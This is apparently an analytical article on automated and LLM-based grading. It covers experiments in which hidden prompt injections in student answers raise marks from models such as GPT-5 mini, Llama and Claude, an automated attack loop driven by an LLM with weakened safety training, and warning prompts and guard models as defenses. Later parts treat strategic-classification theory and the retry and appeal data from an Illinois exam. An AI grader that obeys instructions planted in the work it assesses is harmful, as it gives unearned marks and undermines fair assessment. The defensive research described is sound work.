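$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(a_i') > f(a_i)\right], \qquad \text{average rise} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(a_i') - f(a_i)}{R_i}$$

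The success rate counts any increase, however small. Its mean over all models, subjects and attacks was 56.9 percent.

The results behind that mean differ widely by model. The handwritten injections worked on every answer that Llama graded and raised its marks by 40 to 83 percent of the scale, depending on the subject. They succeeded on 84 to 91 percent of answers with Gemini 3 Flash, 64 to 99 percent with GPT-5 mini and 39 to 92 percent with Qwen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, both the handwritten and the automatically refined injections succeeded on less than 10 percent of answers in every subject. Only the fabricated examples succeeded more often with Claude, on 20 to 72 percent of answers.

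### Why the two results differ

Some of the difference comes from how the teams measured the effect. An average rise of a quarter of a point out of 10 could mean that one paper in four gained a point, a success rate of 25 percent, or that one in forty went from 0 to 10, a rate of 2.5 percent. But the results differ even when both are expressed as average rises. The handwritten injections raised GPT-5 mini's marks by an average of 12 to 43 percent of the scale, whereas GPT-5.2's marks hardly changed in the Wharton study.

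The choice of models probably explains more. Michigan State tested the smaller, cheaper versions from OpenAI and Google and two very small open-weights models. The one small model Wharton tested was also easy to fool. Claude resisted direct orders in both studies. Wharton never tried fabricated examples, so its results can't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 would have withstood the attack that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

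The length of the work may matter too, since an injection of a few lines can be longer than a chemistry answer but is a tiny part of a research paper. Length can't fully explain the results, though, because Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on the longer papers.

The 56.9 percent success rate also includes some noise, because it counts any rise in the mark, and LLMs often give the same answer different marks on different occasions. Suppose a grader gives an answer 2 points out of 3 80 percent of the time, and 3 points otherwise. An injection that had no effect would still appear to succeed 16 percent of the time if the answer were graded once without it and once with it. If five gradings were averaged each time, this would rise to 34 percent, because the averages are less likely to tie.

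Li, Filippov and colleagues graded each answer five times to reduce randomness and tested whether the average rises were statistically significant. They did not report how often marks rose when they graded unaltered answers again, which is needed to correct the success rate. Their results for GPT-5 mini suggest that this correction matters. The automatically refined injections "succeeded" on 22.5 to 31 percent of the answers it graded, but the average rise was at most 3 percent of the scale and was not statistically significant in three of the four subjects. When the researchers added warnings to the grading prompt, the success rate rose to 41 percent. Warnings are unlikely to help an injection, so random variation in grading probably accounts for much of that figure.

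GPT-5 mini is known to be erratic. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had four models each grade a machine-learning homework from 23 students at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar five times. GPT-5 mini gave only 13 percent of the students the same total all five times, and one student's total varied by 6.5 points. GPT-4.1 gave 65 percent the same total each time, and no total varied by more than a point. These totals combine many questions, so marks for single answers would have been steadier.

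Noise can't explain the highest rates, because no amount of it would raise every one of Llama's marks by half the scale. It mostly casts doubt on rates between about 15 and 40 percent with small average rises, which include some of the results used to calculate the mean of 56.9 percent.

Other experiments fit the view that the setup matters as much as the injection. Milani and colleagues gave 32 real exam answers from Hong Kong Baptist University to the mid-2025 versions of six popular chatbots, as a busy teacher might, after adjusting the injections until they worked well. When they uploaded answers one at a time, every injected answer received the grade specified in its injection. Injections for a top grade added 3.8 to 5.6 points out of 12. When they uploaded the whole batch together, the top-grade injections worked only 9 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the chatbot, perhaps because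 a single instruction was a small part of all the text the chatbot had to process. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, injections raised essay grades by an average of 6.43 points out of 27 when the grading prompt had no protection, and every essay gained at least two points.

At the other extreme, the grader that Hajizada and colleagues built for their course puts each answer between markers that students can't forge, strips out invisible characters and moves any out-of-range score to the nearest limit. An instructor reviews every mark before release. The researchers wrote one weak answer to each of three questions and tested each answer with six different injections. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, none of the 18 injections raised a mark. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, all six raised the mark on one question, by an average of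 one point out of 10. All six were compared with the same unaltered answer, so one unusually low mark for that answer could explain the whole effect. On another question, the injections lowered GPT-4.1 mini's marks slightly, because some of them drew attention to the answer's weaknesses.

All these models have since had successors, and nobody seems to have published a test of injections in grading on the models released in late 2026. Newer models may well resist better, judging by the gap between GPT-4o mini and the leading models at Wharton. But schools don't necessarily grade with the newest model, and results for older and smaller models will stay relevant for as long as people use them to grade. In November 2026, Hajizada and colleagues still recommended GPT-4.1, by then an old model, because it was cheap and could run at a setting that keeps its marks stable.

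### Scores, reasons and repeated attempts

The automatically refined attack took the most effort and was the least effective of the three at Michigan State. An LLM with weakened safety training wrote an injection, the researchers' software added it to a batch of practice answers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded them. The attacking LLM then received the new scores and tried again, and the software kept the best version. Researchers originally developed this method to make chatbots break their rules, and in that setting the attacking LLM can read the chatbot's replies. Here it received only scores, so when a mark stayed at 1 out of 3, it could not tell whether the grader had overlooked the injection, rejected it or misunderstood it. Li, Filippov and colleagues think this is why the refinement made so little progress.

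If they are right, releasing written reasons would give attackers some of the information they lacked. In successful attacks, the grader's explanation often mentioned its "updated" instructions, so anyone who read it would know which approach had worked. Nobody has yet run the same refinement with reasons included, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Explaining grades is most likely to help students fool the grader on homework they can resubmit. In an exam with one submission, students see the explanation after the mark is final and can use it only against the same grader on a later exam. A university could therefore give full reasons after a final submission, when students need them for an appeal, with fairly little risk to security. Students can already rehearse on a chatbot at home, so withholding reasons would hide only what is specific to the university's own prompt and model.

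An AI grader's written explanations can also expose a hidden instruction. Milani and colleagues found cases in which DeepSeek and Grok gave the grade specified in the hidden text but wrote an explanation that clearly didn't fit that grade. A teacher who read both would have had reason to inspect the file. Reading the explanations is no substitute for a proper check, however, because when Copilot graded answers one at a time, its explanations usually matched the inflated grade well.

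### Warnings and guard models

The simplest defense is a warning in the grading prompt that tells the model to ignore any instructions in the student's answer. Another is a guard model, a separate model that reads each submission first and rejects those that seem to contain an injection. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested both. The table shows how often injections still succeeded with warnings and with PIGuard, the best guard overall.

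| Grader | Handwritten injections, with warning | Handwritten injections, with PIGuard | Fabricated examples, with warning | Fabricated examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

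PIGuard did much better than the warnings, but the comparison favors it. The researchers assumed that every answer it flagged would get the mark it would have had without the injection. In practice, someone has to find the injected text, remove it and have the answer graded again. (Gemini's 22.2 percent is also puzzling, because a guard that catches about 94 percent of these injections should leave no more than about 6 percent to succeed.)

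Warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1 percent on average, so there is little reason to leave them out. Where the warning goes may matter. The researchers looked at Qwen3-4B's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of a text affects the processing of the rest. A warning placed before the student's answer, stating that everything between two markers was untrusted, cut the attention on the injected text by 54.5 percent. Two other warnings, placed after the answer, cut it by 28 and 32 percent. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences a mark, but it makes sense to tell a model how to treat a text before giving it the text.

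Guard models can do harm, because they sometimes flag honest students. The rate isn't in the published table, but it can be worked out. Against handwritten injections, PIGuard's recall (the share of injections it caught) was 93.9 percent, and its precision (the share of flagged answers that really contained an injection) was 99.6 percent. A guard that detected nothing was right half the time in this test, so about half the answers must have contained injections. With equal numbers of honest and injected answers,

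$$\text{false alarm rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} = 0.939 \times \frac{0.004}{0.996} \approx 0.0038$$

or about 0.4 percent of honest answers.

PIGuard's false-positive rate is low, but most students are honest, so even a low rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose 10,000 students submit work and 1 percent of them try a simple injection. PIGuard would catch about 94 of the 100 cheats and would also flag about 37 of the 9,900 other students, so more than a quarter of those flagged would be innocent. If only one student in a thousand cheated, PIGuard would catch nine cheats and flag about 38 honest students, so four out of five of those flagged would be innocent.

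Honest students may be more likely to be flagged in some subjects than in others. In the test with GPT-5 mini as the grader, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 1.4 percent for answers to questions about artificial intelligence and practically zero for chemistry. Answers about AI probably mention prompts, models and instructions more often, which could make them look like injections. A university that used such a guard in a computer science course should expect a higher false alarm rate than the average.

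A person can check this kind of accusation quickly because the injection is in the file, whereas a suspicion that a student used AI to write an essay is often impossible to settle. The 37 honest students could be cleared within minutes, provided that someone reads the file before the submission gets a zero and that the students learn why the software flagged them. A student who hears only that the submission "could not be graded" doesn't know what accusation to answer. Bar-Ilan University, whose appeals process comes up later, also used a flag for suspected injections.

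Guards are also less effective against unfamiliar attacks. PIGuard caught 88 percent of the automatically refined injections and 78 percent of the fabricated examples. A competing guard, OSS-Guard, caught 96 percent of the handwritten injections, slightly more than PIGuard, but only 6.5 percent of the refined ones and 3.3 percent of the fabricated examples. An institution that tested OSS-Guard only on handwritten injections would have greatly overestimated its effectiveness.

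### How often students try

The best evidence that real students do this comes from a course where it was unusually easy. In spring 2024, 1,028 students at National Taiwan University took an introduction to generative AI in which GPT-4 graded more than half of the assignments. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* that 47 percent of the students tried to manipulate the grader into giving a higher score, and that many found it easy. Software extracted the final score from a set phrase in GPT-4's response, so a student only needed to get GPT-4 to produce that phrase with a high number. The prompt already told GPT-4, after the student's text, to disregard any changes to the criteria or score.

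Students in the course could read the grading prompt, run the grader themselves for free and submit whichever result they liked best. On a two-week assignment they could try about 80 times. The teaching team chose this arrangement partly to avoid appeals, because its human assistants couldn't have handled complaints from so many students. Students who thought a mark was wrong could run the grader again, but others could use the repeated runs to practice fooling it. Even without an injection, a student could rerun the grader until it happened to give a high score.

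The 47 percent is surely far higher than an ordinary course would see. The course was about generative AI, about 80 percent of the students were in electrical engineering or computer science, and many may have been curious about whether it would work. Chiang and colleagues report that the attempts were easy to detect, which is a reasonable argument for letting students experiment as long as somebody reads what they submit.

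Beyond that, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Prompt Injection*, a blog post by the security software company Fluency Security, reports that students in China hid white text in PDF files to influence an AI grader. The account is second-hand and can't be used to estimate how often students do this. Researchers created nearly all the injected answers in the experiments by adding the text to students' work themselves.

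Reporters and researchers have started to look for real cases in other fields. Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 scientific papers posted online before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a study that checked 200,000 real resumes for hidden text. A university could do the same with its archive of submitted coursework by comparing the text that software extracts from each file with the text visible on the page. This would miss injections written in plain view, but it wouldn't depend on students admitting anything, and it would give a measured minimum to replace the assumed 1 percent in the example above.

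## When a known grading rule leads students to study and when to game it

A student who knows how a grader works can use that knowledge to study or to game the grader. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) predict that students will choose whichever activity adds more to the mark per hour. For automated graders, their model suggests that a school can safely publish how much each part of an exam counts if it chooses those weights well, but publishing the expected answers before the exam is riskier.

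### A student with ten hours

In the model, a student has $B$ hours and spends $x_j$ of them on activity $j$. The grader can't observe those hours. It observes only features of the work, such as the score on each part of an exam:

$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big), \qquad \sum_j x_j \le B$$

Here $\alpha_{ji}$ is what an hour of activity $j$ contributes to feature $i$. The function $f_i$ always rises but may flatten, so that later hours add less than earlier ones. The grade depends only on the features. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum, $H = \sum_i \beta_i F_i$, and the student divides the hours among activities to maximize $H$.

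Suppose software grades a two-part exam. Students write explanations in the first part, which the software checks for expected phrases, and solve a problem in the second. An hour of study adds 2 points to each part. An hour spent memorizing expected phrases adds 3 points to the explanations only, and an hour spent memorizing standard solutions adds 3 points to the problem only. These rates come from Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, in which students can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. For simplicity, each further hour of an activity adds as much as the first. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the overall mark.

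| Weights (explanations / problem) | Study | Memorize phrases | Memorize solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 60% / 40% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% / 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% / 80% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

With weights of 80 and 20 percent, ten hours of memorizing phrases earn 24 points and ten hours of study earn 20. With equal weights, memorizing earns only 15 and study still earns 20. Memorizing is the faster way to raise either part alone, but study raises both at once, so it earns more whenever the explanations count for between one third and two thirds of the mark. Edgenuity's keyword questions gave credit for only one thing, so there were no weights to adjust.

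### When no weighting makes study pay

Now suppose the school publishes the expected phrases and standard solutions before the exam, and an hour of memorizing either one now adds 5 points. A student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes on phrases and 24 minutes on solutions. Both scores stay the same, and the student has 12 minutes left to raise them further. Studying is therefore a mistake for anyone who cares only about the mark, whatever the weights. In symbols, this happens when

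$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{study, expl.}}}{\alpha_{\text{phrases, expl.}}} + \frac{\alpha_{\text{study, prob.}}}{\alpha_{\text{solutions, prob.}}} < 1$$

Each fraction is the time a shortcut takes to match an hour of study on one part. The fractions add up to 0.8 hours here, down from 1.33 before the school published the answers.

For any number of activities and features, Kleinberg and Raghavan define $\kappa$ as the fewest hours, in any mix of activities, that match one hour of study on every feature:

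$$\kappa = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\, y_k \ge \alpha_{\text{study},\,i} \ \text{ for every } i$$

An hour of study matches itself, so $\kappa$ is never above 1. If it is below 1, no monotone rule can induce any study. (Under a monotone rule, higher scores never lower the grade, and there is always some score that a student can raise to improve it.) If $\kappa$ equals 1, some weighted sum makes it optimal to spend every hour studying. The proof uses a standard result called linear programming duality. Finding the substitute for study that takes the least time and finding weights that favor study are two forms of the same problem, so if no substitute takes less time than study, suitable weights must exist. It also follows that if no weighted sum can induce study, neither can a more complicated formula, such as one with a minimum score on each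 part or a bonus for doing well on both.

Publishing the weights does not change the $\alpha$ values, but publishing the answers raises the return on memorizing. The size of the increase depends on the exam. A student can learn five model answers in an evening, but learning 300 might take longer than learning the subject, so a school could publish a large bank of questions and answers fairly safely.

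A prompt injection that works is the extreme case, because it can take a minute and raise every score at once. No choice of weights can make studying more attractive than that, so a school has to make the injection fail or make it risky. A school can also discourage memorizing by grading a feature that memorizing doesn't improve. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an example at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where an AI examiner asked students about specific lines of the programs they had handed in.

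Judging people repeatedly rather than once can also encourage honest effort. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models a series of promotions and finds designs under which people advance by honest effort alone, even though gaming remains easier at each step. Courses that build on each other may work similarly, since understanding gained for one exam usually helps with the next, while memorized phrases seldom do.

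### Hiding the rule from students who will guess it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats every response to a rule as gaming. Its example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents start storing unread books in the attic. In the paper's model, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" can then change the features it uses, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected will make a change that leads to acceptance if it costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything.

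Suppose students deserve to pass if their honest score is above 50. Padding an answer takes 0.1 units of effort for each extra point, and passing is worth 2 units to them, so they will pad by up to 20 points to pass. The Jury's best reply is to set the pass mark at 70. Students with honest scores between 50 and 70 then pad their answers to reach it, and those with lower scores don't find it worthwhile. Every decision is correct, but some students who deserve to pass have to pad their answers to do so.

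This is an odd way to judge a school because it counts it as an error when a student reads the rubric, learns the missing material and then passes. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows for real improvement as well as gaming, but still finds that a rule that assumes all adaptation is gaming is safer than one that ignores adaptation when the decision-maker can't easily learn how people's qualifications will change.

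Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions, though they accept that some cases may require it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, go further and show that secrecy can itself cause errors. They define the price of opacity as

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

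where $f$ is the true rule, $\hat f$ is the rule that people infer from examples, and the error is the share of wrong decisions after people have adapted.

In the example above, suppose students think the pass mark is 68. Those with honest scores between 50 and 68 pad to 68 and fail, and those between 68 and 70 do nothing and fail too. Every deserving student between 50 and 70 fails because the guess was two points too low. Had they guessed 72, only those between 50 and 52 would have failed, because they would have thought passing would take more padding than it was worth.

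Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper to simulate how applicants would respond to a secret lending rule. When applicants had seen few past decisions, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen 4,096, the reduction was still about 4 points. In the worst case, the lender rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule. Secrecy hurt people with few connections most, because they had few examples to learn from. Students without older classmates or paid coaching would presumably be in the same position.

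These results apply to a decision-maker who raises the pass mark on the assumption that everyone knows the rule, and then hides the rule. A school that hides its rule but leaves the pass mark at 50 doesn't fail students in this way. Hiding the rule can also reduce errors (a negative "price of opacity"), because a wrong guess sometimes stops an undeserving applicant. However, frequently changing the rule doesn't make it safe to hide. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, as applicants do with last year's admission cutoffs. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than with an open rule.

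A field experiment in Kenya also suggests that disclosing a rule can work if its designer prepares for it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight estimated how hard different behaviors are to fake and gave less weight to the easier ones. Rules built this way outperformed ordinary ones even when participants knew exactly how they worked.

### When it helps to keep students guessing

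The best case for secrecy is for hiding what will count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't tell which parts the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modeled this idea in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. For example, a teacher may want students to learn both facts and argument, without knowing which one each student finds easier. If students know the two count equally, each is tempted to concentrate on the easier one. If a coin toss will decide which counts for more, a cautious student works on both.

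The drawback is that luck partly determines the mark. Ederer and colleagues find that uncertainty is most likely to be worthwhile despite this when students strongly dislike risk, only slightly prefer one task, and are taking an exam that measures both tasks accurately. It isn't worthwhile when students hardly mind risk or when the teacher gains little from balanced effort. Students in this model know the two possible weightings and that a coin toss will decide between them. An ordinary unseen exam works in much the same way, and the school can still publish the rubric and answers afterward.

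Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, finds that schools should announce the exact requirements of a test to students who find learning difficult. If only one of ten topics will come up, a one-in-ten chance may not justify the effort of learning any of them. If the school announces the topic, these students at least learn that one. The announcement harms students who learn easily, because they might otherwise have studied all ten.

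### Adding a risk of being caught

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add checks and penalties to strategic classification. Gaming stops paying when

$$p\,\Delta \ge D$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $\Delta$ is what a person loses if caught, and $D$ is the advantage of gaming over the best honest alternative.

In the exam that gives explanations 80 percent of the weight, memorizing phrases earns 24 points and study earns 20, so $D$ is 4. Suppose the teacher asks some students to explain their answers in person and gives zero to those who can't. If each student has a one-in-six chance of being asked, memorizing earns 20 points on average, the same as study. If the school had published the phrases and memorizing earned 5 points an hour, ten hours would earn 40, and the teacher would have to question half the class to make the two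 equal.

Students respond only to the product of $p$ and $\Delta$, so a 5 percent chance of losing 80 points deters them as well as a 50 percent chance of losing 8. Rare checks with a severe penalty take the school less work, but they are disastrous for an honest student who panics when questioned or whom a guard model wrongly flags. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore find that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose harsher penalties and fewer checks than would be best for everyone. They also find that a school should check only as much as it needs to deter gaming, since any more only adds false accusations. All this assumes that people know the chance of detection beforehand, which is a reason for a school to announce its checks even if it keeps other things secret.

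### Whether students behave like this

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that students know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Many students don't know it, and the Illinois students had mistaken theories about what their grader rewarded. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who are unsure of the rule or of which activities raise which features. A student who underestimates how much studying helps may memorize even when the rule's weights favor studying.

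Even people who know the rule often respond badly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 American adults the true weights that an AI system gave to parts of a college application. Participants had ten hours to divide among the parts, and each part improved more slowly after the first four hours. When the weights were about equal, 21 of 27 people found a best split with two parts and 14 of 25 with four. When the weights were unequal, only 5 of 24 found one with two parts and 1 of 24 with four. Most spent too little time on the part that counted most. In the unequal four-part version, 18 people spent time on the least important part, where every hour was wasted.

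Publishing weights may therefore cause less gaming and less well-directed study than the model predicts. But the survey took about five minutes, and students with a whole term and helpful classmates would probably do better. Equal weights were also easier to get right partly because many different answers counted as best.

Sarne and colleagues tested whether real students respond to a known grading rule. Before the first of two programming exercises, one group was told that the AI examiner would grade the work and the other that automatic tests would. The groups swapped for the second. If students aim at the rule they expect, those expecting automatic tests should have scored higher on those tests. The researchers had required a clear difference on both exercises, and the results didn't meet that requirement. This is weak evidence that students ignore grading rules, because most scores were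 near the maximum and students had chosen their own groups.

The model also leaves out honesty. A student who dislikes cheating will turn down a small advantage from it, just as if a penalty were certain. Honesty probably deters students more from planting hidden instructions than from memorizing, because memorizing breaks no rule. In the Taiwanese course where fooling GPT-4 was easy, 53 percent of the students didn't try. At Bar-Ilan, the examiner flagged no planted instructions in 546 sittings. Some of those students may not have thought of trying, and the Bar-Ilan students also sat in front of two cameras.

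## The Illinois exam: correct answers shown, appeals allowed

In autumn 2019, a midterm in a University of Illinois programming course gave students three tries at one automatically graded question, then showed them model answers and let them appeal. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (Azad, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports how the students used these chances. Hsu and colleagues studied the same course a semester later. The midterm used an earlier version of the same grader, which added up weights for words and pairs of words.

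LLMs had not yet reached classrooms, but the word-pair grader was about as accurate as GPT-4 on this kind of question. Its accuracy was 86 to 88 percent. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial of explaining the grader to students using the same kind of question, cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy was 86 percent. Newer models would probably be more accurate than both, but students still have to decide what to do when a grader that sometimes errs rejects their answer.

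### The question and the rules

The question was one of 24 on a proctored, computer-based exam worth 10 percent of the final grade. Each student got one of eight short pieces of Python code and had to describe in plain English what it did as a whole. For code that loops through a list and adds up the even numbers, "it returns the sum of the even numbers in the list" would be correct, but an accurate line-by-line description would not.

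The researchers first trained the grader on answers invented by teaching staff and older students, who wrote two right and two plausible wrong answers to each question. They then used the grader on homework, marked the students' answers, and retrained it on 500 to 600 answers per question. The retrained grader was 88.8 percent accurate on the exam, compared with 83.4 percent when trained on the invented answers alone, probably because even experienced staff are only moderately good at imagining what beginners write.

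After each submission, the software told the student only "correct" or "incorrect". A student whose answer was rejected could try twice more for full credit. The software showed the model answers only after it had accepted an answer or the student had used all three tries. A student who still had no credit could then compare the rejected answer with the model answers and ask for a person to regrade it.

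The students submitted 1,140 answers. Two researchers marked each one without knowing the grader's mark and settled disagreements with a third. The grader agreed with their marks on 89 percent of answers. It gave credit to 12 percent of wrong answers and denied it to 9 percent of right ones. The following semester, eight of the course's teaching assistants marked 100 exam answers, and the grader was about as accurate as they were (Fowler, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Autograding “Explain in Plain English” questions using NLP*).

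### The price of three attempts

Azad and colleagues allowed retries so that students with a right answer in unusual words could rephrase it. Among students who had submitted at least one right answer so far, the share with credit rose from 93.2 percent after one attempt to 97.7 percent after three. Among those who had not, the share with undeserved credit rose from 14.9 to 32.9 percent.

These percentages give approximate numbers of students. At the end, 196 students who had never submitted a right answer had no credit. They were 67.1 percent of all students who had never submitted one, so that group had about 292 members, and about 96 of them got credit anyway. Similar arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

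| | After one attempt | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a right answer, got credit | about 206 | about 297 |
| Submitted a right answer, denied credit | about 15 | 7 |
| No right answer, got credit | about 56 | about 96 |
| No right answer, denied credit | about 319 | 196 |

The grader rejected right answers from about 15 students on their first attempt. All of them got credit later, about 11 on the second attempt and four on the third. Of the students who started with a wrong answer and later submitted a right one, roughly 75 got credit and seven never did. But about 40 other students got credit without ever submitting a right answer.

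A simple calculation shows why retries have this effect. If a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $q$, and a student submits $k$ different wrong answers, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.12$ and three attempts, this is about 32 percent. It is close to the observed 32.9 percent partly by luck, because one student's guesses tend to resemble each other and not everyone used all three attempts. But any grader that grades each submission separately will have this problem, and an LLM whose marks vary from run to run will have it even when a student resubmits the same answer.

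The researchers found that allowing only one attempt, with a lower threshold for accepting answers, would have let through fewer wrong answers than the retries did for any given share of right answers accepted.

### Rewording an answer or guessing again

The researchers also checked whether each retry reworded the previous answer or changed its meaning. Students reworded 57 percent of the right answers that had been rejected, compared with 42 percent of the wrong ones. They replaced the other 43 percent of right answers with answers that meant something different, and a few of these students then got credit for a wrong answer.

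For students who really had been wrong, changing the answer worked better than rewording it. Changes seem to account for 81 percent of the cases in which these students went on to get credit, and rewording for 19 percent. Some of the students had reconsidered the code and understood it, while others took what Azad and colleagues call "shots in the dark". Only the guessing comes close to gaming, and a student making a third guess may simply hope it is right. The grader could not distinguish guessing from understanding, and the exam gave both full marks.

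If they used retries again, the researchers would probably allow two attempts and deduct 10 to 30 percent from credit earned on the second. The penalty would discourage guessing, and two attempts would be enough for most wrongly rejected students, who needed only one retry. But those students would also lose points, even though the grader had made the mistake. Staff could restore the points on appeal, but then the retries would no longer save them the work of handling appeals. Later exams in the course allowed only one attempt. Five of the 22 students Hsu and colleagues interviewed said this took away their sense of control over their grades.

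LLM graders can explain what is wrong between attempts, which should help both students who want to learn and those who just want a higher score. In *PyEvalAI* (Wandel, Stotko and colleagues, 2025), 20 volunteers in a numerical mathematics course had up to three attempts at practice tasks, with written feedback from an LLM each time. The LLM's scores rose by 25 to 30 percent on average between a student's second-to-last attempt and the last. Some rise was inevitable, because students stop once they have full marks. Human tutors raised or lowered about a third of the LLM's scores, so grading errors may also explain part of the rise. Comparing the tutors' marks across attempts would show how much the answers improved.

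### Were the right students appealing?

After three attempts, 203 students had no credit. The researchers' own marks show which of them deserved it.

| | Appealed | Did not appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was right | 4 | 3 |
| Answer was wrong | 65 | 131 |
| Share who were right | 5.8% | 2.2% |

Azad and colleagues conclude that students "cannot reliably determine" whether the grader has made a mistake. They also call relying on appeals inequitable because it rewards "noisier" students. Their statistical test gave a p-value of 0.20, meaning that if being right had no connection with appealing, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

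That is a weak basis for concluding there is no connection. Students who appealed were 2.6 times as likely to be right as those who did not, but with only seven wrongly denied students, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 11. If one of the three wrongly denied students who did not appeal had done so, the difference would have been borderline statistically significant. The exam would have needed about 40 wrongly denied students for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size.

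The seven were also unusual in that each had started with an answer that the grader rightly rejected, so they had more reason to doubt themselves than a student whose first answer was right. The researchers acknowledge that appeals might be more useful on an exam with one attempt, where more right answers would go without credit.

Better evidence comes from the practice questions of Li and colleagues, which produced many more wrongly rejected answers. Interviewees stood by 78 percent of these, but also by 32 percent of the answers that the software had rightly rejected. In the online survey, students reported a mistake for 53 percent of the wrongly rejected answers and 23 percent of the rightly rejected ones. Students could therefore partly tell the two apart, but they were often wrong.

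Applying the interview percentages to the 203 students in the exam predicts about 68 appeals, five or six of them justified. There were actually 69, four of them justified. If students had no ability to spot errors, two or three of the 69 would have been justified, and the exam results don't rule that out. But 65 failed appeals out of 69 are also compatible with students judging their own answers fairly well. Because 196 of the 203 rejections were correct, even a modest rate of mistaken appeals among those 196 students would far outnumber the few justified ones. With only one attempt, about 15 of 334 rejected students would have been right, and by the same calculation nine out of ten appeals would still have failed.

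This comparison is limited because the interviewees were volunteers with nothing at stake, and most of them expected an A. In an exam, students may also appeal without believing their answer was right, because they might still get the credit.

Students seem able to apply the course's standards. Chen, West and Zilles (2021) ran four rounds of peer grading for *Peer-grading “Explain in plain English” questions* and found that students could generally sort other people's answers into the right categories. Students may find it harder to judge their own answers because they know what they meant by a vague sentence. Several of the interviewees who had written ambiguous answers insisted that they matched the "essence" of the model answers.

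It hardly matters to the course whether students have a little ability to spot errors or none. Appeals alone would have corrected four of the seven mistakes. Marking all 203 rejected answers by hand corrected all seven and didn't depend on who was willing to complain. Hand marking is feasible with one-sentence answers but much less so with 203 essays.

Whoever regrades an answer should preferably not know what the software decided. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review an exercise that came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved an 8, teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the 5 ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had suggested it. After adjustment, the researchers estimate that the AI label increased the distance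 from the fair mark by 22 percent. The label made no clear difference when the suggested mark was too generous, so the bias works against the students who have reason to appeal. Unless the school mixes appealed answers with others, whoever handles an appeal knows that the software rejected the answer. The Illinois researchers avoided this problem by marking everything blind.

### Theories about the grader

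Students saw correct answers during the exam but learned hardly anything about how the grader recognized them. A semester later, Hsu and colleagues found that more than three quarters of students thought it looked for keywords. That is roughly correct, but only one of the 22 interviewees suspected that some words counted against an answer, and only one mentioned comparison with earlier students' answers. The lecturer had told the class that the grader used "NLP" (natural language processing) and was "not bulletproof". Most interviewees had worked out the rest by comparing their own answers with the model answers and seeing which ones got credit.

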